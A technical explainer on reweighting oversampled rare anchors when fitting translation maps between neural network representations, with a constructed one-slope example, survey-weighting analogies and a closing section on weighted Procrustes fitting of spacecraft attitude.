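# Reweighting oversampled rare anchors when fitting maps between representations

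## Translation maps, anchors and why rare states are oversampled

A translation map is a function that takes the internal state of one system to the corresponding state of another. The systems are usually neural networks, and a state is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input. Engineers fit the map using anchors, which are inputs that both systems have processed. Each anchor supplies one matched pair of states. With a good map, engineers can run one network's classifier on another network's states, or search old document vectors with a newer model. Some inputs are rare, but mistakes on them are serious. An engineer may include more of these inputs among the anchors than random sampling would, and must then decide how much weight to give the extra anchors.

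*DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) defines an encoder as a neural network that maps an input, such as an image or a text, to a vector called the input's embedding. The space of these vectors is the encoder's representation, and one vector in it is a state. A useful encoder puts inputs with similar content close together. The information is in which inputs lie near which others and in what direction, and a single number in a vector need not mean anything by itself.

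### The same information in different coordinates

Two encoders can arrange the same inputs in the same way relative to one another but give them different coordinates. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two networks of different design that learn the same image dataset about equally well. One places a Persian cat at coordinates starting 0.82, −0.34, 0.91 in a space of 512 dimensions, and the other places it at coordinates starting −0.47, 0.65, −0.23 in a space of 2,048.

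Much of this disagreement comes from the training objective. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out that the loss an embedding model minimizes usually depends only on distances or dot products between vectors (a dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). Rotating or reflecting the whole space changes none of these, so the loss stays the same. Training therefore favours no orientation, and the one a model ends up with depends on accidents such as its random starting weights.

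Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) showed this effect in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. They trained the same small network from scratch several times on images of handwritten digits, reducing each image to two numbers, and plotted the results. The coordinates differed between plots, but the distances between images were about the same.

Gokmen and colleagues trained two encoders separately, one on optical satellite images and one on radar images of the same places, and fitted maps between them on 8,000 pairs. They checked how often a translated image had its true partner among the ten nearest of 4,000 candidates. The success rate was 7.1% in one direction and 11.4% in the other with a rotation, and 31.7% and 27.8% with a general linear map. Chance is 0.25%, so the two encoders share structure, but a rotation captures only a small part of it.

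### Fitting the map

Write $x_i$ for the state of anchor $i$ in the source system and $y_i$ for its state in the target system. With $n$ anchors, the standard fit picks the map $T$, from some family of maps, that minimizes the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert T(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

Every anchor counts once, which is why this is the unweighted objective. Four families cover most practice:

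- An orthogonal map, $T(x) = Qx$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, can turn or reflect the space but cannot stretch it, so all distances and angles survive.
- A linear map, $T(x) = Ax$ with any matrix $A$, can also stretch, squash and mix directions, but it must send the origin to the origin.
- An affine map, $T(x) = Ax + b$, adds a constant shift and still cannot bend the space, because the same matrix applies everywhere.
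- A small neural network can bend the space and treat one region differently from another, but little constrains what it does in regions without anchors.

For states of 768 numbers, an orthogonal map has 294,528 free coefficients and a linear map has 589,824. The orthogonal fit also has an exact solution, the Procrustes solution, which takes a few lines of code.

Giving a map more freedom does not reliably make it better. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023), Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues translated states between pretrained image encoders and fed them to classifiers trained on the target encoder. On a task with 100 image classes, classifiers averaged 76% accuracy on their own encoder's states and 7% on untranslated states from another encoder. Accuracy was 71% with orthogonal maps, 68% with affine maps and 62% with linear maps.

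The gap between the last two is odd, since every linear map is also an affine map. They had centred the anchor states in both spaces, so the best shift was zero and the two families had the same best fit. But they fitted the linear map by exact least squares and the affine map by gradient descent. They also used roughly as many anchors as the states had dimensions. Least squares can then match the anchors almost perfectly and do badly on other states, and gradient descent probably stopped before reaching that fit. So the number of anchors and the fitting method can matter as much as the family of maps.

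The right family of maps also depends on the pair of systems. When Maiorca and colleagues translated between two trainings of the same autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it), affine maps came slightly closer to the true states than orthogonal maps did (cosine similarity of 0.94 versus 0.90 on handwritten digits). They concluded that such spaces differ by more than a rotation.

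Orthogonal, linear and affine maps each apply a single matrix to the whole space. If typical states in the two systems correspond through one matrix and rare states through a slightly different one, no linear map fits both exactly. The map is then misspecified, and the mix of typical and rare anchors determines which states get the larger errors.

### Choosing the anchors

The simplest way to get anchors is to draw them uniformly at random from the available inputs, as Maiorca and colleagues did. Another way is to cluster the states into k groups with the k-means algorithm and use the inputs nearest the groups' centres as anchors.

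Farthest-point sampling starts from a random point and repeatedly adds whichever point lies farthest from its nearest already chosen neighbour. *Inferring Dislocation Microstructures from X-ray Diffraction via Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses it to thin out a set of simulated crystal defects. The method spreads the selection over the space and avoids near-duplicates, but it ignores how crowded each region is. Sparse regions get far more than their proportional share of anchors, so the method tends to oversample unusual states even if nobody intended that.

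Moschella and colleagues compared these strategies in 2022. Their method describes each input by its cosine similarities to the anchors, without fitting a matrix. If two spaces differ only by a rotation, those similarities are the same in both. The anchors act as coordinate axes in this method, so the findings apply only loosely to maps fitted by least squares. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. An input scores 1 if its true partner is the nearest candidate in the other space, 1/2 if it is the second nearest, and so on.

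| Anchors | Words, FastText to Word2Vec | Images, larger to smaller vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Farthest-point | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| k-means | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| From the 1,000 most frequent words | 0.84 | not applicable |

They judged the strategies comparable and noted that uniform sampling is the easiest to apply and still does well. That is fair for words, but for images it understates the benefit of farthest-point sampling, which gained ten points. The last row, which uses only common anchors, is the closest the comparison comes to varying the mix of common and rare anchors. This choice gave worse results on the vocabulary as a whole when mapping from FastText to Word2Vec, but made almost no difference in the opposite direction (0.97 against 0.98). They describe the whole analysis as preliminary.

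Later work has used clustering for a harder problem, where the correspondence between inputs is unknown. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) clusters each space separately, then matches cluster centres across spaces by comparing their similarities within each space. *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) also uses k-means centres as anchors, but limits them to 20 because the computation needed for matching grows steeply with their number. With so few centres, a class that makes up 1% of the data will usually share a cluster with a larger class nearby, unless it lies far from everything else.

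The main change in 2026 is that some researchers now learn anchors instead of selecting them. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, object that random sampling does not guarantee covering the data. Their anchors are weighted averages of many paired inputs, with weights learned so that the anchors spread out and do not duplicate each other. In one test, which moved a classifier between two quite different image encoders, F1 (a measure of classification accuracy) rose from 57 with random anchors to 79 with learned ones, but they had also changed the similarity measure. With the old cosine measure, learned anchors did about as well as random ones, and with the new measure, random anchors often did worse than before. The improvement needed both changes, so it is weak evidence against random anchors as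 such.

Kim, Hong and Park (2026), in *ReLATE*, go further and let the anchors be free vectors, not tied to any particular input. These anchors still depend on the paired data used to train them, and the researchers list the coverage of that data as a limit of the approach. They compared their method on medical images with others that connect the same two separately trained encoders without changing them. It beat the best of these by 10.8 points on a test of tissue types that captions often name. On prostate cancer grading, where captions describe the relevant detail less consistently, it led by 1.1 points and every method scored below 40%.

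Random anchors are still used, and for some purposes a small number is enough. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026) estimates how closely a forecasting network's representation matches the system it forecasts, using 1 to 999 random anchors. The average estimate stabilized at about 16 anchors, and adding more mainly reduced the variation between repeats.

All these comparisons measure average performance, which can almost completely hide how a method does on a rare class. A method that scores zero on a class making up 1% of the test and 0.94 on the rest still averages 0.93. Moschella and colleagues tested on about 20,000 words drawn at random from the shared vocabulary, so an obscure word counted as much as an everyday one, whereas in running text the everyday word would count for far more. Kim and colleagues report balanced accuracy on their medical tests, which weights all classes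 equally regardless of size but still combines them into one number.

The theory has the same gap, because it bounds only the average error. Maystre and colleagues prove that if two representations disagree about dot products by a root-mean-square amount δ, the best orthogonal map leaves a mean squared error of at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$, where $D$ is the dimension. With $D = 768$, δ = 0.01 and vectors of length one, the bound is about 0.39. Unrelated (perpendicular) vectors have a squared distance of 2, so the map must be decent on average. For a class that makes up 1% of the pairs, though, the same bound limits the mean error only to about 39, a hundred times larger. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is never more than 4, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the rare class.

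### Why anyone would oversample

A class of input, such as chest radiographs that show some uncommon emergency, might make up 1% of use. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would then contain about ten of them, typically between four and sixteen. For a class that makes up 0.1% of use, the expected number is one, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

Ten rare anchors are very few for fitting a map with hundreds of thousands of coefficients. They span at most ten directions in a space of 768. Where rare states vary along other directions, only the typical anchors can constrain the map, and they may not. The engineer also has to hold out some of the ten to test the map. Collecting 200 rare anchors by random sampling would mean running about 20,000 inputs through both systems, but an engineer who knows where to find rare inputs can add 200 directly.

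Milder oversampling of rare states is routine. Moschella and colleagues advise drawing anchors from every class when the task is classification. Taking the same number from each class oversamples the small ones. With 20 classes, for example, a class that makes up 1% of use supplies 5% of the anchors.

### Frequency, sampling and cost

How often a state occurs, how often the engineer sampled it, and how much an error on it matters are easy to confuse. The deployment share, $p$, is the fraction of inputs in real use that are rare states, and it is often poorly measured. The anchor share, $q$, is the fraction of anchors that are rare states. The engineer sets $q$, on purpose or through the choice of sampling method, and oversampling means that $q$ is larger than $p$. How much an error matters depends on what happens downstream, which neither share measures. Errors on a rare state, such as a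 radiograph taken at an odd angle, may be harmless, while errors on some common states are serious.

The unweighted objective contains only $q$. With $E_{\text{typ}}$ and $E_{\text{rare}}$ for the mean squared errors on typical and rare anchors, it equals

$$(1-q)\,E_{\text{typ}} + q\,E_{\text{rare}} .$$

Now suppose that a unit of squared error does $c$ times as much harm on a rare state as on a typical one. The expected harm in use is then proportional to

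$$(1-p)\,E_{\text{typ}} + p\,c\,E_{\text{rare}} .$$

The two expressions rank maps in the same way only if $c = \dfrac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}$. For a class that makes up 1% of use and 10% of the anchors, $c$ is 11. An engineer who fits a map to these anchors without weights in effect treats an error on a rare state as eleven times as harmful as the same error on a typical one.

A relative weight of 11 for rare inputs might be about right, but an engineer who included 100 of them because 100 were available did not choose that figure. With 200 among the 1,000 anchors, the implied weight would have been about 25. Importance weights remove this accidental emphasis by multiplying each anchor's squared error by its deployment probability divided by its sampling probability, though the anchors then determine the map somewhat less precisely. The engineer can then choose $c$ deliberately.

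## A worked anchor set: what reweighting gains and loses

In this constructed example, an engineer has 1,000 anchors, 500 typical and 500 rare, but rare states make up only 1% of use, so $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.5$. Each state is a single number instead of a list of hundreds, and the map is a line through the origin, $y = bx$, so fitting it means choosing the slope $b$. The mean of $x^2$ is 1 in both groups. The right slope is 1 for typical states and 2 for rare ones.

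No single slope fits both groups, so the map is misspecified. With slope $b$, the mean squared error is $(b-1)^2$ on typical states and $(b-2)^2$ on rare ones.

### Importance weights

The importance weight (deployment probability over sampling probability) is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a typical anchor and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a rare one. These weights undo the oversampling, because

$$0.5 \times 1.98\,E_{\text{typ}} + 0.5 \times 0.02\,E_{\text{rare}} = 0.99\,E_{\text{typ}} + 0.01\,E_{\text{rare}},$$

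and the right-hand side is the average error in use. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the same identity for loss functions in general. It holds only if the anchors include every kind of state that occurs in use. If a kind of state has no anchors, there is nothing to weight up.

Without weights, least squares puts the slope halfway, at 1.5, and the error is 0.25 in both groups. With importance weights, the slope is 1.01 and the average error in use falls to 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, but the error on rare states rises to 0.98. Fitting without the rare anchors would give a slope of 1 and a rare error of 1, so the weighted map is hardly better on rare states than a map that ignores them.

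The 500 rare anchors now have a total weight of 10, the same as ten rare anchors in a random sample of 1,000. So an engineer who collects 490 more rare anchors and then applies full importance weights gets roughly the map that random sampling would have given. The extra anchors still let the engineer measure the error on rare states from hundreds of cases instead of ten, and give rare states more influence without relying on a handful of points.

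Weights computed from $p$ and $q$ are also valid only if the rare anchors are a random sample of the rare inputs in use. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a hypothetical study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have liver cancer. The patients have the disease, but they also sought care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, so the comparison can't separate the disease from these other differences. Rare anchors from a convenient archive can be unrepresentative in the same way, and a weight of 0.02 corrects only their proportion in the sample.

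### The trade-off and the cost it implies

Full weights and no weights are two points on a curve. Let $\alpha$ be the rare weight share, the fraction of total weight that falls on rare anchors. The fit then minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)(b-1)^2 + \alpha(b-2)^2 ,$$

and the best slope is $b = 1 + \alpha$. The typical error is therefore $\alpha^2$ and the rare error is $(1-\alpha)^2$. Changing $\alpha$ moves the map along this curve, and no choice of weights gets below it.

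The curve is very steep when $\alpha$ is small, so a little extra weight on rare states barely raises the typical error at first. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a small increase in $\alpha$ lowers the rare error by 99 units for each unit it adds to the typical error. This ratio falls steadily as $\alpha$ grows, reaching one to one at $\alpha = 0.5$.

To pick a point, the engineer needs a value for $c$, the harm of a rare error relative to a typical one. The expected harm is $(1-p)\alpha^2 + pc(1-\alpha)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

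$$\alpha = \frac{pc}{1-p+pc} .$$

| Relative cost of a rare error, $c$ | Best $\alpha$ | Typical error | Rare error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.008 |

Full importance weights are right if errors are equally bad on all inputs, while the unweighted fit to this half-and-half set is right if an error on a rare input is 99 times as bad as one on a common input.

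Whether 99 is a reasonable ratio depends on the application, and the penalty for being somewhat wrong is moderate. If the true $c$ is 10, the unweighted map does three times as much harm as the best one, while full importance weights do only 8% more than the best. If the true $c$ is 1,000, the unweighted map again does about three times the minimum harm, but full weights do eleven times the minimum. So an engineer who knows only that rare errors are between ten and a thousand times as harmful as common ones has a decent reason to leave this set unweighted. Another reason doesn't require estimating $c$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two errors are equal, and any other choice makes one of them larger, so someone who wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible would choose 0.5 whatever the value of $p$.

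The formula can be rearranged as $\alpha/(1-\alpha) = cp/(1-p)$. When $p$ is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly $cp$, so doubling the estimate of how often rare states occur ($p$) has nearly the same effect as doubling the estimate of how much they matter ($c$). An engineer who doesn't know $p$ well therefore needs a defensible estimate only of the product, not of each factor.

### Effective sample size

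So far the example has had no noise. Real anchors do: the source state never predicts the target state perfectly, and each pair is off by some random amount. Averaging over many anchors reduces the effect of this noise, but unequal weights make the averaging less efficient. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted anchors would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

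In the constructed set, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 1,960, so the effective sample size is about 510. Full importance weighting roughly halves the effective number of anchors because the 500 rare anchors now count for very little and the 500 typical ones all count equally.

Now suppose the engineer had drawn 1,000 anchors at random, got ten rare ones, and wanted the rare group to have half the weight. Each rare anchor would need a weight of 50 and each typical anchor about 0.5, giving an effective sample size of about 40. Both sets have an effective sample size of 1,000 when unweighted, and in both the rare group's share of the weight changes between 1% and 50%, but in opposite directions. Many other anchors still determine the fit after a large group is weighted down, whereas weighting up a tiny group makes half of the fit depend on the noise in ten anchors.

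The best argument for oversampling is that weighting up a few rare states gives the same map on average as collecting many, but a much noisier one. An engineer who wants rare states to have a large influence should therefore collect many of them.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, express the same quantity as a fraction of the sample, which here gives 51% and 4%. They connect it to a known bound on how far a weighted fit's true error can exceed its weighted error on the sample. The bound is proportional to one over the square root of this fraction, so it is about three and a half times as large at 4% as at 51%.

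They also prove that, for large samples, adding features to the description of the inputs never raises the effective fraction and can lower it a lot. If fifty independent features each leave 90% of the sample on their own, together they leave 0.9 to the power 50, or about half a percent. An engineer who computes a separate weight for each anchor from its full 768-number state may run into this problem. Weights that depend only on whether an anchor is typical or rare avoid it, because they take only two values, which don't change with the length of the state.

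The formula depends only on the weights. There are still only ten rare anchors, so an effective sample size of 40 does not mean forty anchors' worth of information about rare states.

### Partial weights

An engineer can also apply importance weights partially by raising each one to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, and a power of 1 leaves them unchanged. The idea goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs differs between the data and the eventual use, while the relation between input and output stays the same. Shimodaira showed that in very large samples, full weights are best if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is correct. In moderate-sized samples, the best weights lie in between.

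With a power of one half, the weights in the constructed set become about 0.14 for rare anchors and 1.41 for common ones, and $\alpha$ is 0.09. Using the power $\lambda$ is equivalent to counting a rare error $99^{1-\lambda}$ times as heavily as a common one, so taking square roots counts it about ten times as heavily. The table compares the two anchor sets. The weights reduce the influence of rare anchors towards 1% in the oversampled set and raise it towards 50% in the random sample.

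| Anchor set | Power | $\alpha$ | Effective sample size | Average error in use, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rare, weighted down | 0 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 500 rare, weighted down | 1/2 | 0.09 | 600 | 0.017 |
| 500 rare, weighted down | 1 | 0.01 | 510 | 0.0099 |
| 10 rare, weighted up | 0 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0099 |
| 10 rare, weighted up | 1/2 | 0.09 | 600 | 0.017 |
| 10 rare, weighted up | 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.25 |

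Taking square roots of the weights raises the oversampled set's effective sample size from 510 to 600, which hardly matters. The reason to do it there would be that errors on rare items are serious. In the random sample, it raises the effective sample size from 40 to 600 and gives the ten rare anchors 9% of the weight instead of half. Partial weights mainly help when full weights are extreme, and full importance weights on an oversampled set usually aren't.

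How much of the correction should one apply? For a simple case there is an exact answer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, analyse a linear regression with two groups that share all their slopes and differ only by a constant shift, $\Delta$. They split the expected error into a part due to misfit, which is smallest at $\alpha = p$, and a part due to noise, which is smallest at $\alpha = q$. The noise part turns out to be $\sigma^2 k / n_{\text{eff}}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $k$ the number of coefficients. The best compromise is

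$$\alpha^* = \frac{p + \eta q}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 k}{n\,\Delta^2\, q(1-q)} .$$

With the shares of the constructed set, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, a map with one coefficient has an $\eta$ of 0.004 and a best $\alpha$ of 0.012, so full importance weights are almost exactly right. With 100 coefficients, $\eta$ is 0.4 and the best $\alpha$ is 0.15. The expected error, excluding noise no map could predict, is then 13% lower than with full weights. Errors on rare states count no more than other errors in this calculation. Rare anchors get extra weight only because ignoring half the data makes a map with many coefficients noisy. Translation maps have far more than 100 coefficients, so this effect is probably larger for them, but the formula is an approximation for samples much larger than the number of coefficients, and applying it at 768 would be risky.

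Holstege and colleagues also tested the idea on image and text classifiers, where they had to weight small groups up. They chose the group weights that minimized the error on held-out data and compared the results with those from the standard weights, for five methods on three datasets. Performance on the chosen objective improved significantly, at the 10% level, in 12 of the 15 cases. Most gains were below one percentage point, and the largest was 5.6 points. Gains were larger on the smallest dataset, as the theory predicts. When they cut one of the larger datasets down, the gain was greatest at about a tenth of the original size and smaller at a twentieth, probably because the held-out set had become too small to choose weights reliably. An engineer with ten rare anchors has the same difficulty, but one with 500 can hold out a hundred to choose the weights.

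Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid choosing a single power. They fit a linear model at each of several powers from 0 to 1 and average the fits in proportions estimated from the data. They tested this on US birth records, predicting the weight of babies born in 2024 from samples of 50 to 200 births in 2016. In each trial, they measured how far each method's error exceeded the lowest error of any method. With 50 births, the average excess was 0.0103 squared kilograms for the averaged fit, 0.0112 with no weights and 0.0142 with full weights. Full weights did worse than none at every sample size, and capping the largest tenth of the weights barely helped.

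That is limited evidence against reweighting by default. The samples were small, the two years may not differ much in ways that matter for a linear model, and the researchers had to estimate the weights from data. In their simulations, with a large shift and a clearly wrong linear model, equal weights did well in small, noisy samples but did worse than reweighting as the noise decreased. An engineer who set $q$ deliberately and knows $p$ does not have to estimate the weights, which removes one of these problems.

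Large weights can also be capped. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove that this can make a fit converge faster if the cap is chosen well. Kimura and Hino describe relative weights, which divide the deployment probability by a mixture of the deployment and sampling probabilities. If the mixture is one tenth deployment, no weight can exceed 10. In the random sample with ten rare anchors, the rare weight would drop from 50 to about 8.5, and $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.14. With only two groups, though, each of these methods amounts to choosing a value of $\alpha$. It is simpler to choose it directly by fitting the map at several values, measuring both errors on held-out anchors, and keeping the map with the lowest $(1-p)E_{\text{typ}} + pc\,E_{\text{rare}}$. With $c = 1$, this is what Kimura and Hino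 call importance-weighted cross-validation.

### When one map fits both groups

If the right slope in the example is instead 1 for rare states too, and we add noise with a variance of 1, the unweighted and weighted fits both centre on the right answer. Weighting then corrects no bias and only makes the fit less precise. It raises the standard error of the slope from about 0.032 to 0.044. In the random sample, with its ten rare anchors weighted up to half the total weight, the standard error is 0.16.

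*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a strong version of this. Maximum likelihood is the standard method of choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable, and with ordinary Gaussian noise it is the same as least squares. The paper shows that for a large class of problems with a correct model, no method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood in the worst case by more than a constant factor. It concludes that importance weighting should not be the automatic response to a shift in the inputs.

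The catch is the phrase "correct model". One might hope to make the model correct by making it flexible, for example by replacing the linear map with a neural network. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied this for kernel ridge regression, a method that covers models from plain linear ones to very flexible ones. They found that as the sample grows, the fit approaches the best available approximation to the truth, and that the weights determine what "best" means. If the family contains the true function, every weighting leads to it. If not, equal weights lead to the best approximation for the anchors, and importance weights to the best approximation for use. Flexible families usually come closer to the truth, so the weights matter less, but the problem does not go away in principle. (Adding a ridge penalty, a cost on the size of the coefficients, complicates matters, since lowering a group's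 weight also strengthens the penalty in directions that only that group covers.)

No map is exactly right for both groups, and weights help only if they reduce the error from this mismatch by more than they add through noise. In the constructed set, let the rare slope differ from the typical slope by $\Delta$. With noise of variance 1, the expected error in use is about $0.25\Delta^2 + 0.0010$ without weights and $0.0099\Delta^2 + 0.0020$ with them. The two are equal when $\Delta$ is about 0.06. Below that, the unweighted map is better even when judged by average error in use. If the groups differ by a constant shift and there are 100 coefficients, as in the model of Holstege and colleagues, the threshold is ten times higher.

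### Anchors chosen because the systems disagreed

So far, the engineer could tell from the input alone whether an anchor was rare. But engineers sometimes run both systems on many inputs and add the cases where the outputs don't match, because those cases look informative. This selection depends on the target state itself, which changes the role of the weights.

Suppose the same thousand pairs of numbers came from a setting with no typical and rare kinds of input. Whatever the input, the target state equals $x$ with probability 0.99 and $2x$ with probability 0.01, purely by chance. The average target state is then $1.01x$ for every input, so a line through the origin with slope 1.01 is a correct model. The engineer collects 500 pairs where the systems agree and 500 where they disagree. Unweighted least squares gives a slope of 1.5, which is wrong for every input, and collecting more anchors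 in the same way would not help. Importance weights of 1.98 for the agreeing pairs and 0.02 for the disagreeing pairs bring the slope back to 1.01.

A correct map can be fitted without weights only if the selection does not depend on the target state once the source state is known. Economists call selection that breaks this condition endogenous sampling, and they have long dealt with it in household surveys.

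*What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013) uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that began in 1968. Its designers wanted precise information about poor households, so they added a sample of households that had reported low incomes the year before. In the full sample, 26% of households were poor in 1967. Weighting each household by the inverse of its chance of selection lowers the figure to 12%. The official poverty rate, from a different survey, was 13%.

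That calculation clearly needs weights, because it aims to describe the population and the sample misrepresents it by design. Fitting a regression is closer to fitting a translation map. Solon and colleagues used regressions to estimate the earnings gap between black and white men with the same schooling and potential work experience. The unweighted regression put black men's earnings at 71% of white men's, and the weighted regression put them at 77%. The survey selected households on income, and earnings are a large part of income, so selection depended on the outcome the regression was meant to predict. Solon and colleagues suggest that the extra sample came disproportionately from poor households in the rural South, which probably lowered the typical income of black men in the data more than that of white men.

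Selecting on the outcome is sometimes useful, and King and Zeng recommend it for studying wars. Their data contain one observation per pair of countries per year since the Second World War. Of the 303,814 observations, 1,042 (0.34%) are of pairs at war. Most of the peaceful pairs are countries that have little to do with each other, such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, so a researcher can learn almost nothing about the causes of war from them. By collecting data on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, a researcher can save up to 99% of the variable cost. With equal numbers of each, the weights would be about 0.007 for a war and 1.99 for a peaceful pair, much like the weights in the constructed set.

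They also describe an alternative to weighting, which is to fit the model without weights and then adjust its constant term. This is slightly more precise than weighting if the model is right and somewhat less robust if it is wrong. It works because they use logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes in which selecting on the outcome shifts the constant but leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Least squares lacks this property, and in the example above the selection changed the slope. An engineer fitting a translation map to anchors chosen for disagreement therefore has to weight them, which requires recording how likely each one was to be chosen.

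### Comparing the weighted and unweighted fits

An engineer often cannot tell in advance whether one map fits both groups, or whether the selection depends only on the inputs. Solon and colleagues advise reporting both the weighted and the unweighted fit. If both assumptions hold, the two fits estimate the same map and should differ only by noise. A large gap means that at least one assumption is wrong.

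The slopes in the constructed set are 1.5 and 1.01. The noise has variance 1, so if a single slope were right for the whole set, the difference between the two would have a standard error of about 0.03. The difference of 0.49 is far larger than noise could produce. The usual standard error formula assumes equal noise and equal weights, and King and Zeng found it severely biased for their weighted fits. Solon and colleagues recommend robust standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty from the residuals.

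The two versions of the constructed example, one with two kinds of input and the other with random disagreement, produce identical slopes, so the slopes alone can't show what caused a gap. To tell the versions apart, the engineer can draw fresh inputs of the rare kind without looking at the target states. If their slope is also about 2, the rare inputs follow a different map. If it is about 1, the original anchors looked unusual because someone had picked them for being unusual.

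Solon and colleagues describe a similar piece of detective work on American divorce laws. Estimates of how a change in the law affected divorce rates depended heavily on whether researchers weighted states by population. Leaving out California, the most populous state, brought the weighted estimate closer to the unweighted one. One likely explanation is that the law had different effects in different states, and the weights had let one of them dominate. Refitting a translation map without its most heavily weighted anchors is an equally cheap check. (Weights can also express how noisy each measurement is, which is a separate purpose with its own rules.)

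They warn that when an effect differs between groups, weighting to population shares does not in general recover the average effect, because observations with extreme values pull harder on a least-squares fit. If the rare states in the constructed set had a mean $x^2$ of 4 instead of 1, the importance-weighted slope would be 1.04, although the average of the right slopes would still be 1.01. That is an error for an economist who wants the average effect, but not for an engineer who wants the smallest squared error in use, because 1.04 is the slope that achieves it. The unweighted slope would be 1.8, however, so rare states with large values can dominate a map more than their number suggests.

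Their main advice for cases where groups differ is to model the difference instead of averaging over it. In the constructed set, that means fitting a slope to each group, which gives slopes of 1 and 2 with no misfit. This would be unreliable with ten noisy rare anchors but is easy with 500. The engineer then needs a detector for rare states in use, but it does not have to be very good. Suppose it misses 5% of rare states and falsely flags 1% of typical ones, and each mistake sends a state through the wrong map, with a squared error of 1. The average error in use is then 0.0104, about the same as the 0.0099 of the single importance-weighted map, but the error on rare states falls from 0.98 to 0.05.

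## Spacecraft attitude: fitting a rotation to weighted observations

The constructed set needed only one slope. Spacecraft engineers have worked for decades on a harder fit of the same kind, finding a whole rotation from observations of unequal quality. The rotation describes the spacecraft's attitude, meaning the direction it faces and how far it has rolled. Markley's *Statistical Attitude Determination* gives the range of accuracy that missions need. Accuracy to within tens of degrees can be enough to point solar panels at the Sun, while the Hubble Space Telescope needs thousandths of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

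A camera called a star tracker measures the directions of several stars relative to the spacecraft, and a catalogue lists the directions of the same stars relative to the sky. The attitude is the rotation that carries the catalogued directions onto the observed ones. Each star is an anchor in this fit, with its catalogued direction as the source state $x_i$ and its observed direction as the target state $y_i$, both unit vectors. The fit needs at least two stars in different directions, because with only one the spacecraft could have rolled by any angle about the line to that star.

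In 1965 the statistician Grace Wahba posed the problem of finding the rotation $Q$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \lVert y_i - Q x_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are not negative. If $Q$ may also be a reflection, this is the weighted orthogonal Procrustes problem, and the solution is almost the same.

### Solving the weighted problem

Multiplying out one squared error gives $\lVert y_i \rVert^2 + \lVert Qx_i \rVert^2 - 2\,y_i^\top Q x_i$. An orthogonal map leaves lengths unchanged, so the first two terms do not depend on $Q$. The best $Q$ therefore maximizes $\sum_i w_i\, y_i^\top Q x_i$ and can be found in four steps.

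1. Form the weighted cross-product matrix $B = \sum_i w_i\, y_i x_i^\top$. The sum to maximize equals $\operatorname{tr}(QB^\top)$, where the trace, tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries.
2. Take the singular value decomposition $B = USV^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal, and $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, the singular values.
3. Multiply the outer factors to get $Q = UV^\top$. This is the best choice because the trace equals $\sum_j s_j Z_{jj}$, with $Z = U^\top Q V$. As a product of orthogonal matrices, $Z$ is orthogonal too, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which happens when $Z$ is the identity.
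4. If the application bars reflections, check the determinant of $UV^\top$. A value of −1 means that $Q$ is a reflection, which no spacecraft can perform. Changing the sign of the last column of $U$ before multiplying gives the best true rotation, because that column goes with the smallest singular value and the change costs least there.

The weights enter only through $B$, so a weighted fit takes no more work than an unweighted one.

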